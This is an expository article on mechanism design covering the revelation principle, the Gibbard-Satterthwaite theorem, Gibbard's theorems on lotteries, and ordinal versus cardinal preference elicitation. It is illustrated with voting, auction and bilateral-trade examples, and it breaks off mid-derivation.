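# Truthful reports in general mechanisms: the revelation principle, its limits, and ordinal versus cardinal elicitation

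## Mechanisms, reports and two kinds of preference

Mechanism design is the part of economics and game theory that studies rules for making a joint decision when the participants know things that the rule-maker does not. Such rules include auctions, elections, and the procedure by which a village decides whether to build a bridge and who pays for it. The decision should depend on what people want and know, but only they can supply that information, and they may benefit from misreporting it. A villager who badly wants the bridge has a reason to pretend not to care if her share of the bill rises with the enthusiasm she declares.

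The economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced the subject's central object, the *mechanism*, in 1960. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's economics prize, describes it as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Whitmeyer's *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) gives the same definition in modern notation. Each person $i$ has a set $A_i$ of permitted messages, or *reports*, and an outcome rule $g$ turns each full set of reports into an *outcome* or a lottery over outcomes. A report can be a price, a cross on a ballot paper, a ranking, or a guess about how other people will answer.

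*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) describes a community voting on a housing tax. Landlords want rents to rise and tenants want them to fall, but nobody knows which effect the tax will have. The *state of the world* is this unknown effect: H if the tax raises rents, L if it lowers them. Each resident has a private hunch about the state, called a *signal*, which is either h or l, and h is more common when H is true. The permitted reports are Accept and Reject, and the side with more votes wins.

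A *strategy* is a map from private information to a report. "Accept on h, reject on l" is a strategy for a landlord, and so is "always reject". Strategies may involve chance, as in "accept on h, and on l accept with probability one third". A strategy must specify a report for every signal a resident could have received, because her neighbours cannot see which one she got and have to consider them all.

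In a *direct mechanism*, each person reports one of the possible descriptions of their private information, and the report is truthful if the description is accurate. Much of the theory concerns direct mechanisms because of the revelation principle, the theorem that for any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truth-telling is an equilibrium with the same outcome.

### Two meanings of "type"

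Economists call a person's private information her *type*. The word has a broad and a narrow sense, and switching between them causes much confusion.

The broad sense comes from Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*. If two firms do not know each other's costs, the first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's costs to be, then on what it thinks the second firm expects about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by putting everything that affects a player's choice and that the others may not know, both payoffs and beliefs, into a single list, which represents the "total information available" to that player. We can call this list the player's *full type*. One can then treat the game as if a lottery had drawn a list for each player at the start. Everyone knows the odds of the lottery, but each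 player sees only her own draw.

Deng and colleagues use "type" in the narrow sense. Their model has two types, landlord and tenant. A landlord is anyone who prefers Accept to Reject in state H and Reject to Accept in state L, by whatever margin. One landlord might face ruin if the community wrongly accepts the tax, and another might hardly notice, yet both have the same type. The type also excludes the signal. In Harsanyi's sense, these two landlords have different full types but the same *ordinal type*, which is a ranking of the outcomes, or one ranking for each state of the world.

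Which theorems are true can depend on how much information a participant's type includes. Whitmeyer studies a designer who does not know the probabilities with which types arise, although the participants do. When the revelation principle holds for such a designer depends on whether participants report those probabilities along with the rest of what they know.

### Rankings and strengths of preference

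A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. These numbers can also contain information that a ranking leaves out. Suppose two voters both rank A over B over C, but the first has utilities (10, 9, 0) and the second has (10, 1, 0). They would report the same ranking but choose differently between B for certain and a fair coin flip that yields A on heads and C on tails. The coin flip has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 for each voter. The first voter takes B, which has utility 9 for her, and the second takes the coin flip because B has a utility of only 1.

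The shared ranking is *ordinal* information. The position of B between the other two, near the top for one voter and near the bottom for the other, is *cardinal* information. Choices between lotteries reveal this information and can be used to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The method varies the chance of A in the gamble between A and C until the voter is indifferent between the gamble and B. The first voter is indifferent when A has a 90 percent chance, and the second when it has a 10 percent chance.

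The numbers themselves are partly arbitrary. Multiply a utility function $u$ by a positive number $a$ and add a constant $b$. A lottery that gives outcome $x_k$ with probability $p_k$ used to have expected utility $\sum_k p_k u(x_k)$. It now has

$$\sum_k p_k\,(a\,u(x_k)+b) = a\sum_k p_k\,u(x_k) + b,$$

because the probabilities add up to one. Every lottery's score has stretched by the same factor and moved by the same amount, so their order cannot change. With $a = 4$ and $b = 1$ the first voter's utilities become (41, 37, 1). The coin flip is now worth 21 and B is worth 37, and she still takes B. The second voter's become (41, 5, 1), and he still prefers the flip. What survives every such rescaling is the ratio of the gap between B and C to the gap between A and C, 0.9 for one voter and 0.1 for the other. A change that merely keeps the numbers in the right order does not preserve it. Turning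 the 9 into a 1 is a change of that sort: it leaves the ranking alone and reverses the choice.

Rescaling also shows why we cannot compare utilities across people without a further assumption. If we multiply the second voter's utilities by a thousand, to get (10,000, 1,000, 0), he behaves exactly as before. So the 9 and the 1 only locate B on each voter's own scale, and are no evidence that B would please the first voter more than the second.

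All this assumes that people judge lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences over lotteries can be represented that way if they meet four conditions, but people violate one of these conditions in a well-known example from the economist Maurice Allais. Many would rather have $2,400 for certain than a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so no utility function can produce both preferences. Researchers in mechanism design mostly assume expected utility anyway, as Whitmeyer does.

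Cardinal information is often harder for an outsider to obtain than ordinal information. Harsanyi observes that when the prizes are sums of money, everyone can assume that each player prefers more to less. But the other players may not know how much risk a player would take to get more.

Cardinal information matters even in an election. The ballot does not list gambles, but a resident who does not know the state of the world, or how her neighbours will vote, is choosing between gambles whichever box she ticks. Many models of voting use only rankings, but Deng and colleagues give their voters cardinal utilities because they could not define an equilibrium without them.

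### Dominant strategies and equilibria

A *dominant strategy* is at least as good for a person as any other strategy, whatever the others report. Suppose everybody knows that the housing tax will lower rents. A landlord then wants the tax rejected, and voting Reject is dominant for her because her vote either changes nothing or causes the tax to be rejected. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* when truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone.

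In an *ex post equilibrium*, each person's strategy is best given that the others follow theirs, and it would still be best if she learned everything they know. For example, two carpenters each measure one half of a gap and want a beam that fits, and the mechanism cuts the beam to the sum of their reports. If the first carpenter reports her true measurement, the second should report his truthfully too, whatever hers is. But truth-telling is not dominant, because if the first overstates by ten centimetres, the second does best to understate by ten. Brooks and Du (2021) note in *Tutorial on Robust Auction Design* that the two standards are equivalent under *private values*, where each person's utility from an outcome depends only on her own type. Another person's lie then affects her in the same way as an honest report from someone of a different type.

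A *Bayes Nash equilibrium* is a weaker requirement. Each person's strategy must be best on average, given her beliefs about what the others know and assuming they follow their own strategies. If truthful reporting by everyone is a Bayes Nash equilibrium, the mechanism is *Bayesian incentive compatible*.

The housing tax shows how demanding even this standard can be. In one of Deng and colleagues' examples, every resident is a landlord and receives signal h with probability 0.9 in state H and 0.4 in state L. Suppose they all vote as their signals suggest. In a large community, about 90 percent vote Accept in state H and about 40 percent in state L, so the landlords almost surely get what they want in both. Yet this is not a Bayes Nash equilibrium, because one vote matters only when the others split evenly, and an even split is evidence that the state is L. In a community of eleven, the other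 ten split five to five with a probability of about 20 percent in state L and 0.15 percent in state H. If the two states were equally likely beforehand, a landlord with signal h who supposes that her vote is decisive should still think L about sixty times as likely as H. She does better to vote Reject, unless a wrong rejection would be some sixty times as bad for her as a wrong acceptance.

By contrast, everyone voting Accept regardless of signal is a Bayes Nash equilibrium, since no single resident can change the result. It is a poor equilibrium for landlords, because the tax is adopted even when it lowers rents, and it is an equilibrium only because the definition considers deviations by one resident at a time.

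A *strong Bayes Nash equilibrium* rules such cases out. It is a set of strategies from which no group can deviate in a way that makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Suppose the eleven landlords agree to follow their signals instead of always voting Accept. Their chance of making the right decision rises from zero to about 75 percent in state L and stays above 99.9 percent in state H. When the two mistakes are equally bad, all the landlords gain, so always voting Accept is not a strong Bayes Nash equilibrium.

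Theorists usually allow a small tolerance, ε, and disregard a deviation unless some member of the deviating group gains more than ε. A larger ε makes such a group harder to find, so more strategy profiles count as equilibria, as Schoenebeck and Tao note in *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021). They measure gains *ex ante*, as averages over the signals people might receive. In the landlords' case, following one's signal fails the ordinary Bayes Nash test because a lone landlord gains by switching to Reject. It passes the approximate version of the strong Bayes Nash test in a very large community, because the lone landlord's gain is vanishingly small and no group can gain much when the vote already gives nearly everyone what she wants. The outcome of that vote is the *informed majority decision*, the alternative that more than half the voters would favour if they knew the state.

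### Which vote is truthful?

All of these standards concern whether a strategy is good for the person who uses it, not whether it is honest. In a direct mechanism the two questions are easy to separate, because the honest report is the person's true type, and one can then ask whether reporting it is a good strategy. The votes a ballot paper allows do not correspond to types in this way, so no vote is automatically the honest one.

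Suppose the two voters with utilities (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) vote in an election in which each person names one alternative and the one with the most votes wins. Both believe that a vote for A has one chance in a thousand of turning a victory for C into a victory for A, that a vote for B has two chances in a thousand of turning a victory for C into one for B, and that their votes otherwise change nothing. The first voter expects to gain 0.010 by voting for A and 0.018 by voting for B, so she votes for B. The second expects to gain 0.010 from A and 0.002 from B, so he votes for A. They cast different ballots despite having the same ranking and the same beliefs. Voters were asked to cast a vote, not to report their favourite, so the first voter's ballot is not a false report, though one could call her insincere for passing over A.

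Truthful voting is even harder to define when voters receive signals. A landlord with signal h might think honesty means voting Accept, as the signal suggests. Or she might think it means combining the signal with what she already believed, considering how bad each mistake would be, and voting for whatever then looks best, which could be Reject. Deng and colleagues consider both interpretations and concede that under majority voting, where voters submit votes rather than their preferences, "it is not clear what strategies are considered truthful".

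## 1973 to 1978: which answer counts as honest

A voting rule can be described completely without saying what anybody wants. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, built on this fact. Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, defined a *game form* as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes". It is a mechanism that makes no use of chance, which we can write as

$$g: S_1 \times S_2 \times \dots \times S_n \to X$$

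where $S_i$ is the set of reports open to person $i$ and $X$ is the set of possible outcomes. If the procedure has several rounds, a report is a complete plan for all of them. Gibbard's *voting schemes* are the game forms in which each person reports a ranking of the alternatives.

A game form determines who wins an election, given the ballots, but not whether anybody voted dishonestly. For that one needs a further function $\sigma_k$ for each person $k$, as Vlek (2009), in *Allan Gibbard*, a set of lecture slides on the paper, explains. For every preference ordering $P$ that $k$ might have, $\sigma_k(P)$ is the report that honestly represents $P$. If everyone reports honestly, the outcome is

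$$v(P_1,\dots,P_n) = g(\sigma_1(P_1),\dots,\sigma_n(P_n)).$$

A person *manipulates* the procedure when a different report gets them an outcome they prefer to the one their honest report would have brought. The function $\sigma_k$ determines which report is honest, so the definition has no meaning without it. Manipulability is therefore a property of $g$ and the functions $\sigma_k$ together.

Suppose eleven people each name one of the alternatives A, B and C. The alternative with the most votes wins, and ties go to whichever comes first in the alphabet. Five people name A and five name B. The eleventh ranks C over B over A. If she names C, then A and B tie and A wins, which is her worst outcome. If she names B, then B wins.

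Most people would say that an honest vote is a vote for one's favourite, and by that definition she manipulates the election by naming B. But if everybody knows that C has no chance and takes an honest vote to be a vote for whichever of A and B one prefers, her vote for B is honest. If everyone follows this convention, the election becomes a majority decision between A and B, and nobody can gain by departing from it. However, C then loses even if all eleven people rank it first.

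The ballot paper doesn't determine which convention for honest voting is right. In approval voting, where people may vote for as many alternatives as they like, even the natural convention doesn't identify a single honest ballot, because several ballots seem equally sincere for the same ranking.

Gibbard's $\sigma_k$ depends only on an ordering. The two voters with utilities (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) had the same ranking but voted for different alternatives, so if the same function applies to both, at most one voted honestly. A 2024 definition of truthfulness uses the same kind of function but also lets the honest report depend on a person's signal.

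### The theorem

If people report rankings, the obvious honest report is their true ranking. Gibbard gives an example in which three voters rank four alternatives, and each ballot awards 4, 3, 2 and 1 points from the top down. The first voter's true ranking is x, y, z, w, and the other two voters' is w, x, y, z. If all three are honest, x wins with 10 points and w comes second with 9. But if the third voter submits w, y, z, x, x drops to 8 points and w wins.

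Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson had suggested in 1961 that every voting procedure probably has some such weakness, but they proved a result only for what they called majority games. Gibbard proved a general theorem in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, by a quite different route, in a paper of 1975. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that

- accept every possible combination of rankings,
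- select exactly one alternative, without using chance, and
- allow at least three different alternatives to win, depending on the rankings.

If such a rule is strategy-proof, it is dictatorial, meaning that the same person's favourite among the alternatives that can win always wins. *Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2023) gives a common modern version, which assumes that there are at least three alternatives and that each of them can win.

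The theorem does not hold for votes between two alternatives or for rules that use chance. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof, as in the housing vote when everybody knows what the tax will do. So is drawing a ballot from a hat and choosing the alternative at the top of it. The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because a rule counts as manipulable if some voter, for some combination of rankings, could gain by misreporting. Vlek points out that people may not be in that position, may not know it, or may be too honest to take advantage.

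Gibbard derived the theorem from a broader one about game forms. A game form is *straightforward* if every person has a dominant report for every ordering they might have. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, a person who can secure any of those outcomes by choosing the right report.

This version does not mention honesty, so redefining the honest vote does not avoid it. It also covers ballots that ask for grades or numerical scores. In the election with eleven voters, the supporter of C has no dominant vote. She should name B if five of the others name A and five name B. But if five name A and five name C, she should name C, because otherwise A wins the tie.

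### Why only a dictator is left

Gibbard's proof, which Vlek outlines, reduces the problem to one that the economist Kenneth Arrow had already solved. Given a straightforward game form, let $\sigma_i(P)$ now stand for a dominant report for person $i$ with ordering $P$, whether or not anyone would call that report honest. Then $v$, defined as before, is a strategy-proof voting scheme, and it remains to show that $v$ has a dictator.

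The argument is easiest to follow when nobody is indifferent between alternatives. Suppose x wins under a strategy-proof rule, and one person then changes her ranking without letting any alternative overtake x. Then x must still win. If w won instead, she must have ranked x above w before, or she would have gained by reporting her new ranking. By the same reasoning, she must now rank w above x. That means w has overtaken x, which contradicts the assumption.

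Next, we compare two possible winners, x and y. We move both to the top of everyone's ranking, keeping each person's order between the two, and put all the other alternatives below them in some fixed order. If everyone prefers x to y, x wins, because x wins for some combination of rankings and we can get from that combination to this one without letting anything overtake x. Now suppose the people who prefer y switch the two, one at a time. A third alternative can never win, because the person who had just switched would do better by reporting her previous ranking. So either x or y wins, and we say that the winner beats the other.

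These comparisons satisfy Arrow's conditions. If everyone prefers x to y, then x beats y, and the result for x and y depends only on how people rank those two. The comparisons also cannot form a cycle. Suppose x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x. If we move all three to the top of every ranking, one of them wins, by the same argument as before. Suppose it is x. If we then move y down to its place among the other alternatives, x still wins, because nothing has overtaken it. But only x and z are now at the top, so z should win, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out y and z as winners.

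Arrow's theorem says that, with at least three alternatives, the only social rankings that meet these conditions are dictatorial. So there is a person $k$ such that x beats y whenever $k$ prefers x to y. This person is also a dictator for $v$. If $k$'s favourite were x but another alternative y won, we could move x and y to the top of everyone's ranking without letting anything overtake y. Then y would beat x, which contradicts the fact that x beats y whenever $k$ prefers x.

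### Strength of preference without lotteries

A strategy-proof rule that doesn't use chance cannot respond to how strongly people prefer one alternative to another. A footnote in *Continuous Cardinal Incentive Compatible Mechanisms are Ordinal* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2014) gives the argument. Suppose that people report utility functions. Hold everyone's report fixed except one person's, and consider two utility functions, $u$ and $u'$, that give her the same strict ranking. Suppose the rule selects $a$ if she reports $u$ and a different alternative $b$ if she reports $u'$. If both functions rank $a$ above $b$, she will report $u$ even when her true utility function is $u'$. If both rank $b$ above $a$, she will report $u'$ even when her true utility function is $u$. Either way, the rule is not strategy-proof.

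So the outcome must be the same for both functions, which makes the rule *strongly ordinal*. It must treat (10, 9, 0) and (10, 1, 0) alike, so its designer might as well ask for a ranking. The argument works whether or not the rule is dictatorial, and even when only some rankings are possible.

This holds only if rankings are strict. Suppose a person likes $a$ and $b$ equally and dislikes $c$. A rule could select $a$ if she dislikes $c$ a lot and $b$ if she dislikes it only a little. She has no reason to lie about how strongly she dislikes $c$, because she doesn't care whether $a$ or $b$ wins, although other people may care.

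Ehlers and colleagues also note that the argument does not carry over to Bayesian incentive compatibility. There, each report gives a person some chance of each alternative, even if the rule is deterministic, and two utility functions that rank the alternatives identically can rank these sets of chances differently.

### When the outcome is a lottery

The same difficulty arises if the rule uses chance, as many voting rules do to break ties. Gibbard argued in 1973 that we cannot tell whether a voting system is manipulable until we know how it breaks ties, and that if it breaks them by lot, its outcomes are lotteries. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) studies *decision schemes*, which are rules that turn strict rankings into lotteries.

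In a decision scheme, a person's honest report depends only on her ranking, but whether she gains by lying can depend on her utilities. Suppose three people vote by naming their favourites, with ties broken by lot. One names B and another names C. The third ranks A over B over C. If she names A, each alternative has a one-in-three chance of winning, and if she names B, then B wins for certain. If her utilities for A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, voting for B instead of A raises her expected utility from about 6.3 to 9. If they are 10, 1 and 0, it lowers her expected utility from about 3.7 to 1.

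Gibbard calls a decision scheme manipulable if a person could gain by lying under at least one utility function that fits their true ranking, so a strategy-proof scheme must make honesty best under all of them. Stochastic dominance makes it possible to check this without going through every utility function. One lottery *first-order stochastically dominates* another, for a given ranking, if for every alternative x it offers at least as high a chance of x or something better. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, observes that this is equivalent to giving at least as much expected utility under every utility function with that ranking.

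The case of three alternatives shows why. Suppose a person ranks A over B over C. We can rescale her utilities to $(1, t, 0)$, where $t$ lies between 0 and 1. Let honesty give the alternatives probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, and let a lie give them $q_A$, $q_B$ and $q_C$. Honesty improves her expected utility by

$$(p_A - q_A) + t\,(p_B - q_B) = (1-t)\,(p_A - q_A) + t\,\big[(p_A + p_B) - (q_A + q_B)\big].$$

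The right-hand side is a weighted average of two differences: how much honesty raises her chance of A, and how much it raises her chance of A or B. Stochastic dominance means neither difference is negative, so honesty is at least as good for every $t$. Conversely, if honesty lowers her chance of A, she will lie when $t$ is close enough to 0, because she then cares about almost nothing but getting A. If honesty lowers her chance of getting A or B, she will lie when $t$ is close enough to 1.

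For example, the lottery (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) dominates (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) because the chance of A is 0.4 instead of 0.3, and the chance of A or B is 0.8 instead of 0.6. In the election with three voters, neither lottery dominates the other, because honesty raises the chance of A from 0 to 1/3 but lowers the chance of A or B from 1 to 2/3. A designer who sees only rankings cannot tell which voters would lie, so the scheme fails the test.

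### Gibbard's theorem on voting and chance

Some decision schemes give voters no reason to lie. Gibbard's examples are to draw a ballot from a hat and choose the alternative ranked first on it, or to draw two alternatives from a hat and hold a majority vote between them using the submitted rankings. In the second scheme, a lie changes the result only if it turns the voter's own vote against the alternative they prefer of the two. Tossing a coin to decide which of these schemes to use also gives voters no reason to lie.

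Gibbard calls a decision scheme *unilateral* if only one person's ballot can affect the outcome, and *duple* if only two fixed alternatives can ever win. By the theorem, every strategy-proof scheme is a probability mixture of schemes that are each unilateral or duple. This means it is equivalent to drawing one of those schemes at random, with fixed probabilities, and applying it to the ballots.

Carroll's summary of the theorem describes the one-person components as dictatorial, but they need not give that person her favourite. In the earlier election with four alternatives, the points could serve as lottery tickets instead of the highest score winning. This amounts to drawing a ballot at random and then choosing its first, second, third or fourth alternative with probability 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1. If everyone is honest, w has 9 of the 30 tickets, x has 10, y has 7 and z has 4. The third voter's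 lie changes these to 9, 8, 8 and 5. She ranks w over x over y over z, so the lie gives her favourite no more tickets and moves two from x to alternatives she likes less. She therefore no longer has a reason to lie. But z still wins more than 13 percent of the time, although all three voters prefer y to it.

Gibbard's proof starts from two properties that together are equivalent to strategy-proofness. First, moving an alternative up one place on a ballot must never lower its chance of winning. Second, if a voter rearranges her top few alternatives among themselves, their combined chance of winning must stay the same. Without the second property, a voter might be able to raise the combined chance of her top two by switching them. If she likes both almost equally and everything else far less, she will switch them even when the new order is false.

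When a voter switches two neighbouring alternatives on her ballot, probability can therefore move only between those two. Gibbard then shows that this amount is the sum of two parts. One depends only on this voter's own ranking, and the other only on how all the voters rank the two alternatives against each other. The first parts add up to the unilateral schemes, and the second parts to the duple schemes.

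Suppose there are at least three alternatives, and an alternative must have no chance of winning if there is another that everyone prefers. Then a strategy-proof scheme must be a mixture of dictatorships, a result Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. Drawing a ballot from a hat meets this requirement, but the lottery tickets do not.

One might also require that a mechanism never choose a lottery when everybody prefers another. Drawing a ballot from a hat fails this requirement. Suppose two voters have utilities (1, 0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9, 1) for x, y and z. Drawing a ballot gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5, but both would get 0.9 from y. Gibbard proves that only an outright dictatorship is strategy-proof and always meets the requirement. Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, similarly shows that a mechanism that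 respects unanimity and does not leave too much to chance is either manipulable or dictatorial.

Gibbard regards mixtures of unilateral and duple schemes as "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide anything. The theorem does not extend exactly to ballots that allow ties. For example, a scheme that lets a second person choose among a dictator's tied favourites is strategy-proof but is not such a mixture. Gibbard answers that any strategy-proof scheme must still behave like such a mixture whenever nobody is indifferent, and he considers that restriction bad enough.

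### Reports other than rankings

The 1977 theorem leaves open whether a mechanism could do better if voters reported more than a ranking. If they could report that they like y nearly as much as their favourites, a strategy-proof mechanism might be able to choose y. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, addresses this by allowing any finite set of reports. A game form is now straightforward if each person has a dominant report for every possible utility function, so people with the same ranking may have different dominant reports.

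The conclusion is nearly the same. A straightforward game form is again a probability mixture of unilateral and duple game forms, once each person's reports are restricted to a set that still contains a dominant one whatever their utilities.

Strength of preference can now affect the outcome, but only in a limited way. Suppose we draw one voter at random and let her choose between B for certain and a coin flip between A and C. A voter with utilities (10, 9, 0) would choose B, while one with utilities (10, 1, 0) would choose the coin flip. Each has a dominant report, which reveals something that a ranking would not. But the mechanism uses this information only to give the chosen voter the lottery she prefers, without weighing her preference against anyone else's. In a duple component, strength of preference has no effect, because a person who faces only two possible outcomes wants the best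 chance of the better one, however much she prefers it. Aanund Hylland later proved a related theorem for mechanisms in which people report their utilities directly.

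## 1979 to 1982: the revelation principle

In his 1973 proof, Gibbard turned a game form into a voting scheme that replaces each person's submitted ranking with their dominant report for that ranking. In *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (1979), Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin generalized this step into a theorem about mechanisms and proved a companion theorem for Bayes Nash equilibrium. Both theorems are versions of the *revelation principle*.

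The idea resembles proxy bidding on eBay, where bidders tell the site the most they would pay and the site bids for them. The dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design* describes an "interface layer" around an existing mechanism. People report their preferences to the layer, which plays the mechanism for them as well as they could have played it themselves. They have no reason to misreport their preferences, because the layer would then play well for somebody with different ones.

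### The two proofs

Suppose a mechanism $g$ has an equilibrium in which each person $i$ sends the report $\sigma_i(\theta_i)$ when their type is $\theta_i$. We can build a direct mechanism $h$ from it:

$$h(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n) = g(\sigma_1(\theta_1),\dots,\sigma_n(\theta_n)).$$

Everyone states their type to this mechanism, which computes the report that a person of that type sends in the equilibrium of $g$ and enters those reports in $g$. If everyone is truthful, the outcome is the same as in the original equilibrium, whatever their types. It remains to show that nobody gains by lying.

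Consider a person $i$ of type $\theta_i$ who is thinking of claiming to be $\theta_i'$. Let $\theta_{-i}$ be the types that the others report, $\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$ the reports that $h$ computes for them, and $u_i(x,\theta_i)$ the utility that $i$ gets from outcome $x$. If every $\sigma_i$ is a dominant strategy in $g$, then

$$u_i\big(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i),\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i'),\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big),$$

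because $\sigma_i(\theta_i)$ is at least as good for her as any other report in $g$, whatever the others send. The left side is her utility from telling $h$ the truth, and the right side is her utility from the lie. The inequality holds whether or not the others are truthful, so $h$ is strategy-proof.

If the strategies form only a Bayes Nash equilibrium, the inequality still holds on average:

$$E\big[u_i\big(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i),\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big] \;\ge\; E\big[u_i\big(g(\sigma_i(\theta_i'),\sigma_{-i}(\theta_{-i})),\theta_i\big)\,\big|\,\theta_i\big].$$

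Here $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the others' true types, and the average uses the beliefs that a person of type $\theta_i$ has about them. We now have to assume that the others are truthful, because only then does $h$ compute the reports they would have sent in $g$. Truth-telling is then best for $i$ too, so $h$ is Bayesian incentive compatible.

In both proofs, lying to $h$ has the same effect as sending $g$ a report meant for another type. The person could already have done that in $g$ and would not have gained by it, so "nobody can gain by lying to himself" (Myerson 2007, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*).

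If the original strategies are random, $h$ has to do the randomizing itself, so it may be random even when $g$ is not. Truth-telling is an equilibrium of $h$, but Dasgupta and colleagues warn that $h$ may also have equilibria in which people lie and the outcome is worse.

### A mechanism that halves your bid

In a first-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays her bid. Suppose there are two bidders. Each knows what the item is worth to her and thinks its value to the other is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's utility is her value minus the price, and the loser's is zero.

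A bidder who bids her full value gains nothing even if she wins, so she should bid less. In equilibrium, each bidder bids half her value. If the other bidder does this, his bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and ½, so a bid of $b$ in that range wins with probability $2b$. A bidder with value $v$ therefore expects to gain $2b(v-b)$, which is highest at $b = v/2$.

The direct mechanism asks both bidders for their values and halves them. If the other bidder is truthful, a bidder who reports $r$ wins with probability $r$ and pays $r/2$ when she does. Her expected gain is

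$$r\left(v-\frac{r}{2}\right) = \frac{v^2}{2} - \frac{(v-r)^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $r = v$. A lie costs her half the square of its size. If her value is 0.8, she expects to gain 0.32 by reporting it. If she reports 0.6, she pays 0.3 instead of 0.4 but wins less often, and her expected gain falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If she reports 1, she is certain to win but pays 0.5, which also leaves her with 0.30.

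Truth-telling is an equilibrium here but not a dominant strategy. If she knew the other bidder had reported 0.2, she would report slightly more than 0.2 and pay about 0.1 instead of 0.4. The first-price auction gives her the same incentive, and the conversion cannot remove it. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the other person's bid. Her own bid affects only whether she wins, and she wants to win exactly when the price is below her value, so bidding her value is dominant.

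### Who found it, and the extension to hidden actions

Several researchers found the Bayesian version independently. Myerson lists Holmström (1977), Rosenthal (1978), Dasgupta and colleagues (1979), Myerson (1979), and Harris and Townsend (1981), who all built on work by Gibbard (1973) and Robert Aumann (1974). Publication order is a poor guide to who found it first, because Myerson circulated the discussion paper that became his 1979 article, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*, in 1977, the same year as Holmström's contribution, a doctoral thesis.

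Dasgupta and colleagues credit Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with a special case of the dominant-strategy version in 1977. They also point out that Gibbard and the economist Theodore Groves allowed arbitrary messages in their 1973 papers. Because Gibbard and Groves were looking for dominant strategies, they were in effect looking for truthful direct mechanisms.

Myerson's 1982 paper extended the principle to people who act as well as report. A firm's owners, for example, may want a manager to tell them what she knows and to work hard, but may be unable to observe either her knowledge or her effort. Myerson imagines a mediator who collects a confidential report from each person and then sends each a confidential recommendation. Under an arbitrary mechanism, people might lie in their reports and ignore the recommendations. In the equivalent direct mechanism, the mediator works out which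 lies they would have told, what recommendations they would then have received, and how they would have acted. The mediator recommends those actions, so honesty and obedience form an equilibrium.

When nobody has private information, only obedience is at issue, and the incentive-compatible mechanisms are what Aumann called *correlated equilibria*. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, illustrates them with a game based on one of Aumann's. One player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right, with these utilities:

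| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player who chooses Up or Down. Down and Left gives both players 4, but it is not an equilibrium, because the first player would switch to Up and get 5. Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than Up and Right, each with probability one third, and tells each player only their own part. If the first player hears "Down", the second is equally likely to have heard "Left" or "Right". Down and Up then both give the first player an expected utility of 2.5, so the first player has no reason to disobey. If the first player hears "Up", the second must have heard "Left", so Up gives the first player 5 and Down gives 4. The second player's position is symmetrical. Each player's expected utility is about 3.33, compared with 2.5 in the equilibrium where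 both choose at random without a mediator.

### Searching every mechanism at once

A designer could try more mechanisms than anyone could list, with any number of rounds, offers and counter-offers. But any outcome that one of them produces in equilibrium is also the outcome of a truthful direct mechanism. The designer can therefore search only the truthful direct mechanisms, which are easy to describe. They are the rules that satisfy a set of inequalities, one for each type and each lie that a person of that type could tell. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that direct mechanisms are not meant to describe real institutions. After finding the best one, a researcher can "translate back" to something more realistic, for example by replacing the mechanism that halves reported values with an ordinary first-price auction.

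The principle also makes impossibility proofs much shorter. We can convert any mechanism that achieves a goal in equilibrium into a truthful direct mechanism that achieves the same goal. To prove that no mechanism can achieve a goal, we therefore only need to show that no truthful direct mechanism can.

In an example from Myerson's 2007 lecture, a seller has a single object that is worth either $0 or $80 to them and either $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each knows their own value and thinks the other's two values are equally likely. A trade can benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20. A natural plan is to ask both for their values and, if both can gain, set the price halfway between them. Under this plan, a seller with value $0 expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 50 = $30 from reporting honestly, but ½ × 90 = $45 from claiming a value of $80.

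Other prices might seem to offer a way out. Suppose the object changes hands whenever a trade can benefit both. Let the price be $a$ when the values are $0 and $20, $b$ when they are $80 and $100, and $c$ when they are $0 and $100. The seller with value $0 has no reason to claim $80 only if

$$a + c \ge b,$$

and the buyer with value $100 has no reason to claim $20 only if

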